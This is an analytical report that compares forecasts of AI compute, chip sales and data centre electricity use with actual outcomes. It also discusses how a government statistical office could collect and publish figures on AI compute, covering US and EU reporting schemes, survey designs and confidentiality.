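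Between March 2025 and mid-2026 the stock grew about 2.55-fold a year, faster than Dean expected, probably because of the growth in packaging. TSMC's packaging capacity averaged 2.1 times as much in 2025 as in 2024, close to the doubling Dean assumed before he reduced it by a factor of 1.2 for manufacturing difficulty. Sales of compute grew 2.7-fold, so compute sold per unit of packaging capacity grew about 1.3-fold, near his 1.35. His two main assumptions were therefore roughly right, but the reduction was too cautious.

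He was less accurate about logic wafers. He thought a shortage of them was very unlikely to hold back AI chips before the end of 2027, but TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have been full since late 2025. This has not yet pushed the total below his projection.

To reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, the stock would have to grow about 2.2 times a year from its mid-2026 level, with a range of 2.1 to 2.3 because the starting figure is uncertain. The stock grew faster over the past year, by 2.6 times. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million at the end of 2026, pass 100 million around September 2027 and end that year near 130 million.

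The required growth in sales is a more useful guide than growth in the stock, which lags behind it. Buyers added about 19 million H100e in the year to mid-2026 and would have to add another 69 million in the following 18 months to meet the projection. Sales would have to grow about twofold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The projection therefore allows for a moderate slowdown, but if sales stayed at their level of the past year, the stock would be only about 60 million at the end of 2027.

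#### Companies and training runs

Dean also projected each company's share of the stock. He calculated his figures for the end of 2025 by adding the purchases he projected for that year to his estimates for the end of 2024.

| Company | Dean's projection, million H100e | Epoch AI's estimate, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 | 5 |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| xAI | 1.5 | 0.64 |

The errors for Google and Meta were 15% to 20%, larger than for the world total. Dean's xAI figure was more than twice Epoch AI's estimate, probably because he took the company's announcement of about $30 billion in spending on AI servers at face value. He was closer on the leading AI developer, which he modeled on OpenAI. He projected that it would use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI at the start and end of the year imply about 0.9 million if growth was steady.

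The training runs in the scenario have been harder to match to known runs. Dean projected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP ending in May 2025, twice the size of the largest known run, Grok 4. The scenario's next model would have finished training in February 2026 after 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No public estimate is that high, but the leading developers rarely disclose their training compute, so a run of that size could have gone unannounced.

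### Which quantities researchers predicted well

| Projection | Quantity | Years ahead | Projected growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training run | 5.4 | 10× | 4.2× |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest training run | 5 | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Cotra, 2020 | Software efficiency | 5 | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Largest training run | 3 | 3.7× | 5× |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest training run | 1 | 3.2× | 3.9× |
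| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest cluster or site | 2 | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Dean, 2025 | World stock | 1.25 | 2.25× | 2.55× |

The rows for the largest training run show different actual rates because they cover different periods. For example, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was 24 times as large as GPT-4's, which is growth of 3.9 times a year since GPT-4. The row for the largest cluster compares Aschenbrenner's clusters with Epoch AI's sites.

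Researchers' projections were most accurate for physical hardware one or two years ahead. A large data centre takes more than a year to build, chipmakers sell much of their output in advance, and TSMC announces its plans for packaging. Dean could predict much of 2026's hardware from plans that already existed in April 2025. The world's stock is also spread across many buyers, so a company that spends less than it promised, as xAI apparently did, has little effect on the total.

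The size of the largest training run depends on how much one developer decides to spend and how long it keeps its chips on one model. Researchers' projections of that size have been both too high and too low. Since 2018, however, their projected growth rates have been within about 35% of the actual rates. Those errors were all on the low side, which may be because researchers reasonably expected that such fast growth could not last.

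Software progress was the hardest of Cotra's projections to check because nobody can measure it directly. Researchers have to infer it from the compute that different models need for the same task, and the estimate depends on which task they choose.

The accuracy of a projection depends as much on its time horizon as on the quantity projected. Dean's growth rate was about 12% too low, which has produced only a small error in 15 months. Over five years, the same shortfall would make the projected stock almost a factor of two too low, or about eight months behind. OpenAI's trend line failed badly partly because extending it for five years compounded the error in its growth rate.

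Future projections of the largest training run will also be harder to check. Epoch AI has limited data on the leading closed models released after early 2025, because their developers no longer publish enough to estimate their compute. Company accounts still contain evidence of chip sales, so anyone will be able to check Dean's projection of 100 million soon after the end of 2027.

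## Industry and energy projections checked against outcomes

AI researchers project compute in operations and chips, while chipmakers, market analysts and energy agencies project the same build-out in dollars or terawatt-hours. Since 2023, the dollar forecasts have mostly been too low. Of the electricity forecasts, some have been too high and others too low.

### The trillion-dollar chip market

In April 2022 the consultancy McKinsey, which advises chip companies, forecast that yearly sales of semiconductors of all kinds would reach $1 trillion by 2030. McKinsey's *What's driving the semiconductor market* projects growth of about 7% a year, from $590 billion in 2021 to $1,065 billion in 2030. McKinsey's *The semiconductor decade* assumed that prices would rise about 2% a year and that supply and demand would return to balance after the pandemic shortages. It forecast that cars would be the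 fastest-growing market and that computing and data storage would grow only 4% to 6% a year.

McKinsey's forecast of chip sales was very close for four years. Steady growth along its path gives $767 billion for 2025, when actual sales were $796 billion. For 2026 the path gives $819 billion, but sales passed $1 trillion by August, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). McKinsey had forecast the first trillion-dollar year for 2030.

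The industry's own bodies did little better with only months to go.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Chip sales in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) | about $1.0 trillion |
| June 2026 | World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) | $1.51 trillion |
| October 2026 | SIA | more than $1.6 trillion |
| December 2026 | WSTS | $1.80 trillion |

The February figure is from Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Led Boom to Turn Chips Into Trillion-Dollar Industry* (2026). Sales had passed it by the end of September, totaling about $1.23 trillion over the first three quarters. Third-quarter sales alone were $517.7 billion (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*).

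SIA represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, according to tEDmag's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase from Q4 2025 to Q1 2026* (2026), and chip companies run WSTS, which compiles their sales. Both bodies benefit when the market looks large, yet their forecasts for 2026 were far too low.

Most of the surprise was in memory chips. Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reports that WSTS expects memory sales to rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026, accounting for 79% of the market's growth. WSTS attributes the rise partly to higher prices, and other figures suggest that their effect is large. Third-quarter chip sales were 146.8% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). Shipments of silicon wafers rose only 13.4%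 by area over the same period, according to the trade association SEMI (2026), so sales per square inch of silicon more than doubled. Some of that increase reflects a shift to more valuable chips, but chip revenue is clearly a poor measure of the quantity of chips, and a worse one of AI compute.

Newer forecasts for 2030 are already out of date. McKinsey's *Computing to propel chip boom* puts the market at $1.6 trillion that year, partly because it uses a wider definition than the earlier $1 trillion forecast and includes activity missing from chipmakers' reported revenue (van Gerven, 2026). WSTS uses a narrower definition but expects the market to exceed $1.6 trillion in 2026. In July, *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (Huang, 2026) reported a projection that WSTS now expects the industry to beat three years early, with sales of $2.6 trillion in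 2027.

### AMD's forecasts of the AI chip market

AMD has raised its forecast of the AI chip market repeatedly.

| Date | Forecast | Target year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | $150 billion | 2027 |
| December 2023 | $400 billion | 2027 |
| 2025 | $500 billion | 2028 |
| November 2025 | $1 trillion, for all AI data centre hardware | 2030 |
| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion | 2030 |
| October 2026 | nearly $1.5 trillion | 2030 |

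Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* (2023) dates AMD's first forecast to a year before the second, while Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) dates it to August 2023. AMD also raised its estimate of the 2023 market by half, from $30 billion to $45 billion, while that year was still under way.

No independent body totals the AI chip market, so the best available figure is AMD's own estimate of about $200 billion for 2025 (AMD, 2026). The $150 billion forecast assumed growth of 50% a year from $30 billion, which gives about $68 billion for 2025, a third of that estimate. The $400 billion forecast implies about $134 billion for 2025, two-thirds of the estimate. That forecast is probably too low for 2027 as well, because Nvidia alone had data centre revenue of $75.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026, or about $300 billion a year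 at that rate.

AMD's forecasts are hard to compare because their scope changes. TipRanks' *Why AMD Doubled Its AI Data Market Forecast to $1T by 2030* describes the $1 trillion forecast of November 2025 as covering the "total AI data center market" and as double the earlier $500 billion. But the $500 billion was for AI chips alone and for 2028, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026). S&P Global (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion forecast as a market for chips "and system", which could include the processors and networking in a complete rack.

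AMD gains when investors believe the market will be large. In September 2026 its finance chief suggested that the total market for all its products could reach $2 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030, up from AMD's July estimate of $2 trillion. The shares rose about 6% that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Spikes 6%* (2026). So far the forecasts have not been too high despite this incentive, but the 2030 figures are still untested.

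### A review of forecasts from 2023 and 2024

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, by Bajarin (2026) of the market research firm Creative Strategies, reviews old forecasts by a range of analysts. The table lists the forecasts that can now be compared with an outcome. The last two rows use figures from Broadcom's accounts and Epoch AI's packaging estimates.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
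| All chip sales, 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion |
| All chip sales, 2025 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion |
| Memory sales, 2024 | $130 billion | $165 billion |
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue, fiscal 2025 | about $14 billion | $20 billion |
| Advanced packaging capacity, 2025 (wafers a month) | 25,000–30,000 | about 54,000 on average |

The forecasts for the whole market were within about 10% of the outcomes, but the errors were larger for the parts closest to AI. According to the August 2023 packaging forecast, packaging was unlikely to hold back production after 2024. But in early 2025, the four largest AI chip designers were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity.

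Many of Bajarin's largest gaps compare an old forecast with a newer one, although he warns that a newer forecast only shows that expectations have moved and that "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong". He says the 2027 market for AI chips will be 5.8 times as large as an analyst predicted in 2023, but that ratio relies on his firm's model, whose estimate he gives as $720 billion in one place and $770 billion in another. His packaging comparison uses a later forecast of more than 80,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025, which makes the miss look about threefold, but it was about twofold against the average for the year.

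His firm's current model puts total chip sales in 2026 at $1.79 trillion, almost exactly the December forecast from WSTS, but includes only $550 billion to $570 billion of memory, about half the WSTS figure. Different definitions may explain part of the gap in memory, or two large errors may have cancelled out in the total. For 2027, the firm's figure for AI chips alone exceeds the $691 billion that WSTS expects for all logic chips, the category that includes processors of every kind.

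Bajarin also doesn't name the original forecasters, so readers cannot tell whether he chose typical forecasts or the worst ones. Creative Strategies sells research on AI infrastructure, and the article directs readers to the firm's newer reports. The article does include some forecasts that were too high. In one survey, technology chiefs predicted nearly universal use of AI by the end of 2024, but a later survey found that only 30% of companies had put it into production that year.

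### Half of America's electricity

The most famous bad forecast of computing's electricity use appeared in *Forbes* in 1999. Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. Mills had made the underlying estimates for the Greening Earth Society, a group set up by a coal cooperative.

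Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the claim by counting equipment and multiplying the count by measured power use. They found that all office and network equipment used about 74 TWh a year, or 2% of US electricity. A decade later, data centres used about 2% of US electricity.

Berkeley Lab's own later projections missed in both directions.

| Projection for US data centres | Projected use | Outcome |
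|---|---|---|
| 2007, for 2011 | more than 100 TWh | about 70 TWh in 2014 |
| 2016, for 2020 | 73 TWh | 76 TWh in 2018, 176 TWh in 2023 |
| 2024, for 2028 | 325–580 TWh | |

The 2007 and 2016 projections both assumed that recent trends would continue. Electricity use had doubled in about six years before the 2007 projection, but growth then almost stopped, partly because of the financial crisis and partly because companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which waste much less electricity. The 2016 projection assumed that this slow growth would last, just before companies began to install AI servers in large numbers. The top of the 2024 projection's range is 1.8 times the bottom for a date only four years ahead.

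The IEA, an intergovernmental agency, has a shorter record. In January 2024 it projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining together would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026. Its central figure was about 800 TWh, of which about 640 TWh was for data centres and 160 TWh for mining. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and another year of 17% growth would take them to about 570 TWh in 2026. The central projection for data centres would then be about 12% too high, and the top of the range would be much further off.

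The IEA's next projection, in April 2025, was that data centres alone would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. A constant annual growth rate between those figures gives 476 TWh for 2025, 2% below the IEA's later estimate of 485 TWh. This is a weak test because it covers only one year and the IEA produced both the projection and the estimate.

The IEA has barely changed its projection since then. In February 2026 it expected data centres to add more than 460 TWh between 2025 and 2030, compared with 206 TWh in the previous five years, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in 'new era' for energy, says IEA* (2026). That again gives about 945 TWh. In November it raised the total to 1,000 TWh, with AI-focused facilities accounting for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*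 (2026). The November projection comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies. It assumes that grid connection delays and several years of shortages in advanced packaging, memory and power equipment will hold back growth.

### Why the errors went both ways

Demand for computing has changed in sudden jumps. McKinsey published its forecast about eight months before the release of ChatGPT, when computing looked like a mature market with moderate growth. No smooth curve could have come within 4% of chip sales in 2025 and also predicted that sales would more than double in 2026.

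The early electricity projections were too high because efficiency improved. In the 2000s, companies ran many servers that were idle most of the time, in rooms with wasteful cooling. Moving the work to cloud data centres removed much of that waste, a saving that companies can make only once. AI chips keep improving, but developers have used the gains to run larger models for more users, so total electricity consumption has risen.

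Announced demand often does not materialise. CNAS notes that during the chip shortage after the pandemic, buyers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough, and chipmakers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with spare factories and heavy losses. Data centre plans may be similarly inflated. The IEA found that planned capacity in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand their grids can support, and expects that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

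Those losses made manufacturers cautious, which helped cause the current shortage. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI was rising fast. New factories take years to build, so when demand jumped again, output could rise only slowly and buyers bid up prices. Some types of memory became more than seven times as expensive during 2025.

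Dollar forecasts have moved much more than electricity forecasts, probably mainly because, when factories are full, unexpected demand raises the price of chips much more than the number of chips, and only the number affects electricity use. Between February and December 2026, forecasts of that year's chip sales rose by 80%. Over 19 months, the IEA raised its electricity projection for 2030 by 6%.

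Power and chip supply also affect each other. A company that expects to run short of electricity orders fewer chips, so chipmakers build fewer factories. A forecaster who studies only one of them can miss this.

### Projections to 2030 and 2031

The boldest current projections are in gigawatts of AI data centre capacity. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future with AI, projects that the world will have about 370 GW by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. It draws on a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project of 435 GW by 2030 but revises it down, projecting that a shortage of chipmaking machines will slow annual growth from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

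Working back one year at that final rate gives about 300 GW in 2030. At 70% load, that capacity would use about 1,800 TWh a year, nearly twice what the IEA expects all data centres to use. The IEA's figures imply only about 540 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2030, or roughly 90 GW at the same load. No reasonable load assumption would close that gap.

Part of the difference may come from the starting growth rate. Europe 2031's historical rate of 3.4-fold a year is close to Epoch AI's 3.3-fold, which is a figure for computing power. Electric power grows more slowly because compute per watt improves. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and compute per watt grows 1.4-fold, as it has at the largest sites, power grows about 1.8-fold.

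**Chip production.** Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, will exist by 2031 and could make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If AI got half of their capacity, that would be 390 to 430 GW, which the site treats as a cautious upper limit. Half is a large share to assume, because the four main AI chip designers used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. But chipmakers are expanding, and their spending on equipment of all kinds rose 45% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $48.8 billion (SEMI, 2026).

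**Power.** Europe 2031 assumes that companies will complete most announced projects, which would raise Europe's AI capacity from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to 21 GW in 2031. Most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, where the IEA doubts that the grids can supply everything developers have planned. The IEA also tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres worldwide. They had an estimated 17 GW of capacity in September 2026 and will have about 50 GW when complete, less than a seventh of 370 GW.

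A data centre draws about twice its chips' rated power, so a gigawatt supports about 417,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems, each rated at 1,200 watts. At the 2025 price of about $37,000 per GPU, they cost about $15.4 billion. Growing from 30 GW to 300 GW would therefore take about $4.2 trillion for chips alone. The IEA expects an additional $4 trillion of investment by 2030 for chips, buildings and energy equipment together. AMD's projection is closer to that of Europe 2031. If the AI chip market in AMD's projection grew steadily from $200 billion to $1.4 trillion, buyers would spend about $3.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030.

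It is uncertain whether companies can raise that much. Epoch AI found in June that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth will depend more on borrowing and outside investors. Its August study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the largest AI companies from expanding.

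| Projection | Main assumption | Published figure that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| WSTS: chip sales of $2.6 trillion in 2027 | AI investment continues and memory sales grow by half | WSTS's own sales total for 2027 |
| AMD: AI chip market of nearly $1.5 trillion in 2030 | Demand to run AI agents keeps rising | AI revenue in the accounts of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, added together |
| Berkeley Lab: 325–580 TWh in the US in 2028 | Depends on chip shipments and how hard they run | The laboratory's next estimate of US use |
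| IEA: 1,000 TWh worldwide in 2030 | Shortages persist and slow construction | The IEA's estimate of actual use in 2030 |
| Europe 2031: 370 GW by 2031 | AI gets up to half of EUV capacity | Epoch AI's estimate of the power of all AI chips, doubled to cover whole data centres |

Only the WSTS total is a direct count of sales. The AMD forecast is the hardest to check, because company accounts mix AI chips with other products and AMD has changed its definition of the market. Europe 2031's projection can be checked as early as the start of 2027, when capacity would have grown from 30 GW to about 66 GW at 2.2-fold growth or 54 GW at 1.8-fold growth. Its assumption about machines is also easy to check, because ASML, the only company that makes them, reports how many it sells.

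## What an annual official publication would need

Checking a projection requires an outcome to compare it with. For AI compute, the outcome data come from Epoch AI, which works from public evidence and cannot require companies to answer questions. A government could require answers, but it would first have to decide what to publish, how often, whom to ask and how to protect the answers.

### The contents, line by line

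| Line | What the office would publish | Best public figure now |
|---|---|---|
| Reference date | Last day of a quarter, counting chips that have reached their buyers | Mid-2026 |
| World stock | H100e, with and without an allowance for retired chips | About 31 million |
| Additions | H100e delivered in the quarter and over the past year | About 19 million in the year to mid-2026 |
| Second unit | Inference capacity on a fixed workload | Up 4.6-fold in a year |
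| Power | Combined rated power of the chips | Just over 10 GW at the end of 2025 |
| Makers | Each large maker's share, where the law allows | Nvidia about two-thirds at the end of 2025 |
| Owners | Hyperscalers, other companies, governments | Five hyperscalers 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Countries | Share by location | United States 72%, China about 10% |
| Intervals | A 90% interval for every figure | A factor of about 1.5 either way for most chips |
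| Coverage | Share of compute that makers reported themselves | No official reports |
| Revisions | Old value, new value, date and reason | Epoch AI's changelog |
| Open data | Number of chips of each type, with the weight for each unit | Epoch AI's tables |

Most of these figures already exist in some form, but for different dates. The American share of 72% covers chips supplied from 2022 to mid-2026, while the hyperscalers' share of 71% is for the stock at the end of 2025. An office could make the figures comparable by using one reference date throughout, without collecting new data.

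The office should count chips on delivery because makers know when they ship a chip, but only its owner knows when it goes into use. The office could add a separate count of chips in operation once it had a survey of owners.

Whenever the office changed the weights behind its two units, it would have to publish the old and new series side by side for a while, so that readers didn't mistake the change of method for growth. It would need to take the same care when adding a maker to the data, because the resulting increase would also look like growth.

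Intervals for the total are harder to calculate than intervals for one maker, because the errors for different makers can be related. Suppose the estimates are 13.5 million H100e ±16% for Nvidia's chips, 4 million ±40% for Google's and 2.7 million ±50% for everyone else's. If the three errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total of 20.2 million is uncertain by about 15%. If a single mistake pushes all three in the same direction, the uncertainty rises to 25%. An office would have to say which assumption it had made.

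### An annual figure is old when it appears

If a stock grows by a factor *g* each year, a figure that is *t* months old shows only a fraction of the present stock:

fraction shown = *g* to the power −*t*/12

If the stock of AI compute grows 2.5 times a year, a nine-month-old figure equals 50% of the current stock, and that share keeps falling until the office publishes the next figure. The table gives the share at the same growth rate on the day of publication, just before the next release, and on average between the two.

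| Schedule | Age of the latest figure | Fraction shown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 9 months after the reference date | 9 to 21 months | 50% falling to 20% | 33% |
| Annual, 6 months after | 6 to 18 months | 63% falling to 25% | 41% |
| Annual, 3 months after | 3 to 15 months | 80% falling to 32% | 52% |
| Quarterly, 6 months after | 6 to 9 months | 63% falling to 50% | 57% |
| Quarterly, 3 months after | 3 to 6 months | 80% falling to 63% | 71% |

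Moving from annual to quarterly releases improves the average about as much as publishing an annual report four months sooner. Long delays are common in official data on this industry. The EU has required data centres to report their energy use since 2024. The European Commission published an analysis of the first reports, which covered 2023, in July 2025, at least 18 months after that year ended. A compute figure that old would be about a quarter of the present stock.

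Readers can update an old figure by assuming that growth continued, and this works well over short periods. If they assume 2.5-fold annual growth when the true rate has fallen to 2-fold, their estimate will be 12% too high using a six-month-old figure and 40% too high using an 18-month-old one.

A yearly total also hides turning points. Suppose sales of compute grow by a factor of 2.5 a year until June and then stay flat. Sales for that year would still be about 2.05 times the previous year's, which looks like a mild slowdown. Quarterly figures would show two quarters without growth.

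The best arrangement is probably a short quarterly release and a fuller annual report. The quarterly release would cover world stock, additions and power. This is feasible even from public evidence, since Nvidia reports about a month after each of its quarters ends. The annual report would add the splits by owner and country, which can wait because shares change slowly. The hyperscalers' share, for example, took almost two years to rise from 63% to 71%. The annual report would also correct the quarterly estimates.

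### Powers that governments have, and have lost

The U.S. government has come closer than any other to collecting these figures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or owned, with its location and total computing power. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September in the Federal Register (2024).

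Under the proposal, companies would have notified Commerce every quarter of clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and links faster than 300 gigabits a second, including clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. The speed threshold equals about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations or about 100,000 counting 16-bit operations, and Commerce did not specify which to count. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or models.

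This would have produced a good record of the largest sites but a poor estimate of total compute. A company with twenty clusters just below the threshold would have had nothing to report. The reported total would also have grown faster than actual compute, since more clusters would have crossed a fixed threshold each year.

The public would not have seen the answers either. Commerce planned to collect them under the Defense Production Act, a law on industries that matter to national defence. The act forbids publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

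Commerce had not finalised the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act is separate from the order, so a later administration could use it to restore the reporting duty as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

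American energy surveys, by contrast, are expanding. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, surveys utilities about their electricity sales. Aldern reported in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that these surveys group customers into classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, so nobody can pick out the data centres.

EIA's first attempt to survey a kind of data centre directly covered cryptocurrency miners and started under emergency authority. The agency obtained approval in January 2024 and was seeking comments on an extension by February, according to EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024). Two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and EIA halted it, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

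The agency has since moved more slowly. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies running data centres. The questions covered electricity consumption, cooling, backup power and servers. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey and said it planned a second round in at least three more states.

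EIA proposed that national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centres designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power, enough for roughly 480 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. EIA expects 1,400 respondents a year, each spending about 8.7 hours, at a combined cost of $1.16 million. It would publish only national totals. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies would have to reply. Comments close on 26 January 2027, so there is still time to propose a question on the number of AI chips.

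商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) describes two further measures that would identify large electricity users through their suppliers. A bill that Congress passed on 1 December requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of utilities. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal that utilities enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. A pending House bill would go further on publication by requiring operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to file yearly environmental reports, which would be public except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

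The EU already runs a reporting scheme for data centres under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. Their reports include the site's owner, location, opening date, installed IT power and measured electricity use. The Commission publishes totals for each member state and for the EU, and keeps each site's data confidential.

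The most useful items for a compute statistic are installed IT power, which limits the number of chips, and the IT equipment's electricity use, which indicates how heavily it was used. Operators do not report how many AI chips they have, so a building full of GB200s and a building of ordinary servers can look alike in the reported data.

From August 2027, the next stage of the scheme is due to give each site a public label with a grade for power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its IT equipment uses. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings and Consults on Minimum Performance* (2026) gives the best grade as 1.15 or less and the worst as above 1.9. Researchers who estimate IT power from a building's total could use these values instead of assuming an overhead. But the labels will not include each site's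 total electricity use, and centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt from reporting, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires reports on models rather than buildings. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training. The Commission publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so the list need not include how much compute each model used. The notices are of little help in estimating the world's stock of AI compute, which by mid-2026 was large enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in under three minutes at peak speed.

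| Scheme | Who reports | Data that bear on compute | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting | Companies with the largest clusters | Location and computing power | Nothing | Revoked in 2025 |
| EIA-872 | US data centres of 1 MW or more | Electricity use, perhaps servers | National totals | Proposed |
| EU data centre reporting | EU data centres of 500 kW or more | Installed IT power, electricity use | National and EU totals; PUE labels planned | In force |
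| AI Act notification | Developers of large models | Training compute of each model | A list of models | In force |

### Three ways to collect the numbers

A statistical office could estimate the totals from public evidence, as Epoch AI does. This needs a small team and no new law, and no company can refuse to take part. Accuracy depends on what companies choose to disclose, so the method has worked well for Nvidia and much worse for Amazon and Huawei. The estimates also become less accurate when companies disclose less, as Chinese owners of supercomputers have done.

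Alternatively, the office could send chipmakers a mandatory, confidential questionnaire. This is the cheapest way to get an accurate total because so few companies make these chips. If 15 makers each filed four returns a year and spent 8.7 hours on each, as EIA expects for its own form, they would spend about 520 hours a year in total, or roughly $50,000 at EIA's rate of $94.94 an hour. The office's staff would cost more than that, and the makers would need extra time in the first year to set up their records.

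The form would need exact definitions. Nvidia's chief executive has counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs, so a form that asked for "GPUs" could produce a figure double the number of chips. Each designer should report every chip made to its design, whoever bought it, so that Google would report the TPUs that went straight to Anthropic. That would remove the need to work out Google's purchases from Broadcom's accounts.

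Chipmakers don't know which chips are running or which have been scrapped. Only the owners do, and the EU's experience shows that data centre operators can't always answer for them, because the operator of a co-location data centre may not know what is in its tenants' servers. For the first two years the EU let such operators estimate how much of their floor space their figures covered, and it allows them to collect data from tenants anonymously. A chip survey should therefore go to whoever owns the servers and ask where they are, so that operators and tenants don't both count the same servers.

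A register would list every AI chip with its serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. In principle it could provide every line of the publication, but it would be far more work. Data centres held about 20 million AI chips in August 2026, according to one press count. If entering each chip took one minute, the initial entries alone would take 330,000 hours, 27 times the annual burden of EIA's proposed survey, although owners could save much of that time by registering whole racks.

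Owners who had broken export rules would have a strong incentive not to register. Their chips would already be in the makers' sales figures, so a register would improve the breakdown by country more than the world total. A register is probably not worth the expense if its only purpose is to produce a statistic.

| Design | Cost | Accuracy | Effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from public data | A small research team | Good for Nvidia, poor for Amazon and Huawei | None directly, but companies can disclose less |
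| Mandatory survey of makers | Perhaps $50,000 a year for companies, plus staff | Close to exact for the makers that reply | One large maker's refusal would ruin the total |
| Survey of owners | About $1.2 million a year for US data centres, on EIA's figures for a similar survey | Good for location and use | Moderate, unless the largest owners refuse |
| Register of chips | By far the highest | Best in principle | Worst for smuggled chips |

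Each refusal matters much more when a survey has few respondents, and a voluntary survey that Nvidia declined to answer would be useless. For the same reason, a statistical office should report its response rate as the share of computing power covered, rather than the share of companies that responded.

A survey under American law would cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD but not Huawei. Omitting Huawei would have little effect on the world total, since even the highest estimate of its 2025 output is only about 4% of the compute added that year. The office could fill the gap with a public estimate. The best design is therefore a compulsory survey of makers, estimates for those the law doesn't cover, and a few questions about chips in the energy surveys that governments are already setting up.

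### Keeping one company's answer secret

Companies will answer questions even when they do not want their answers published. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas power grid, sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data centre projects in 2026 on the governor's orders, and 95% of the projects replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then asked for permission to publish individual answers, but only six projects had agreed by early December. It has since offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates. Confidentiality has also been one of the main difficulties of Europe's reporting scheme, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*.

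Publishing only totals doesn't keep each company's figure confidential when a few companies make up most of a total. Suppose an office published the total compute of all chips that cloud companies had designed for themselves, and that at the end of 2025 Google had 4 million H100e, Amazon had 1 million and everyone else had 0.1 million. The published total would be 5.1 million. Amazon could subtract its own 1 million and learn that Google had at most 4.1 million, which is within 2.5% of the true figure.

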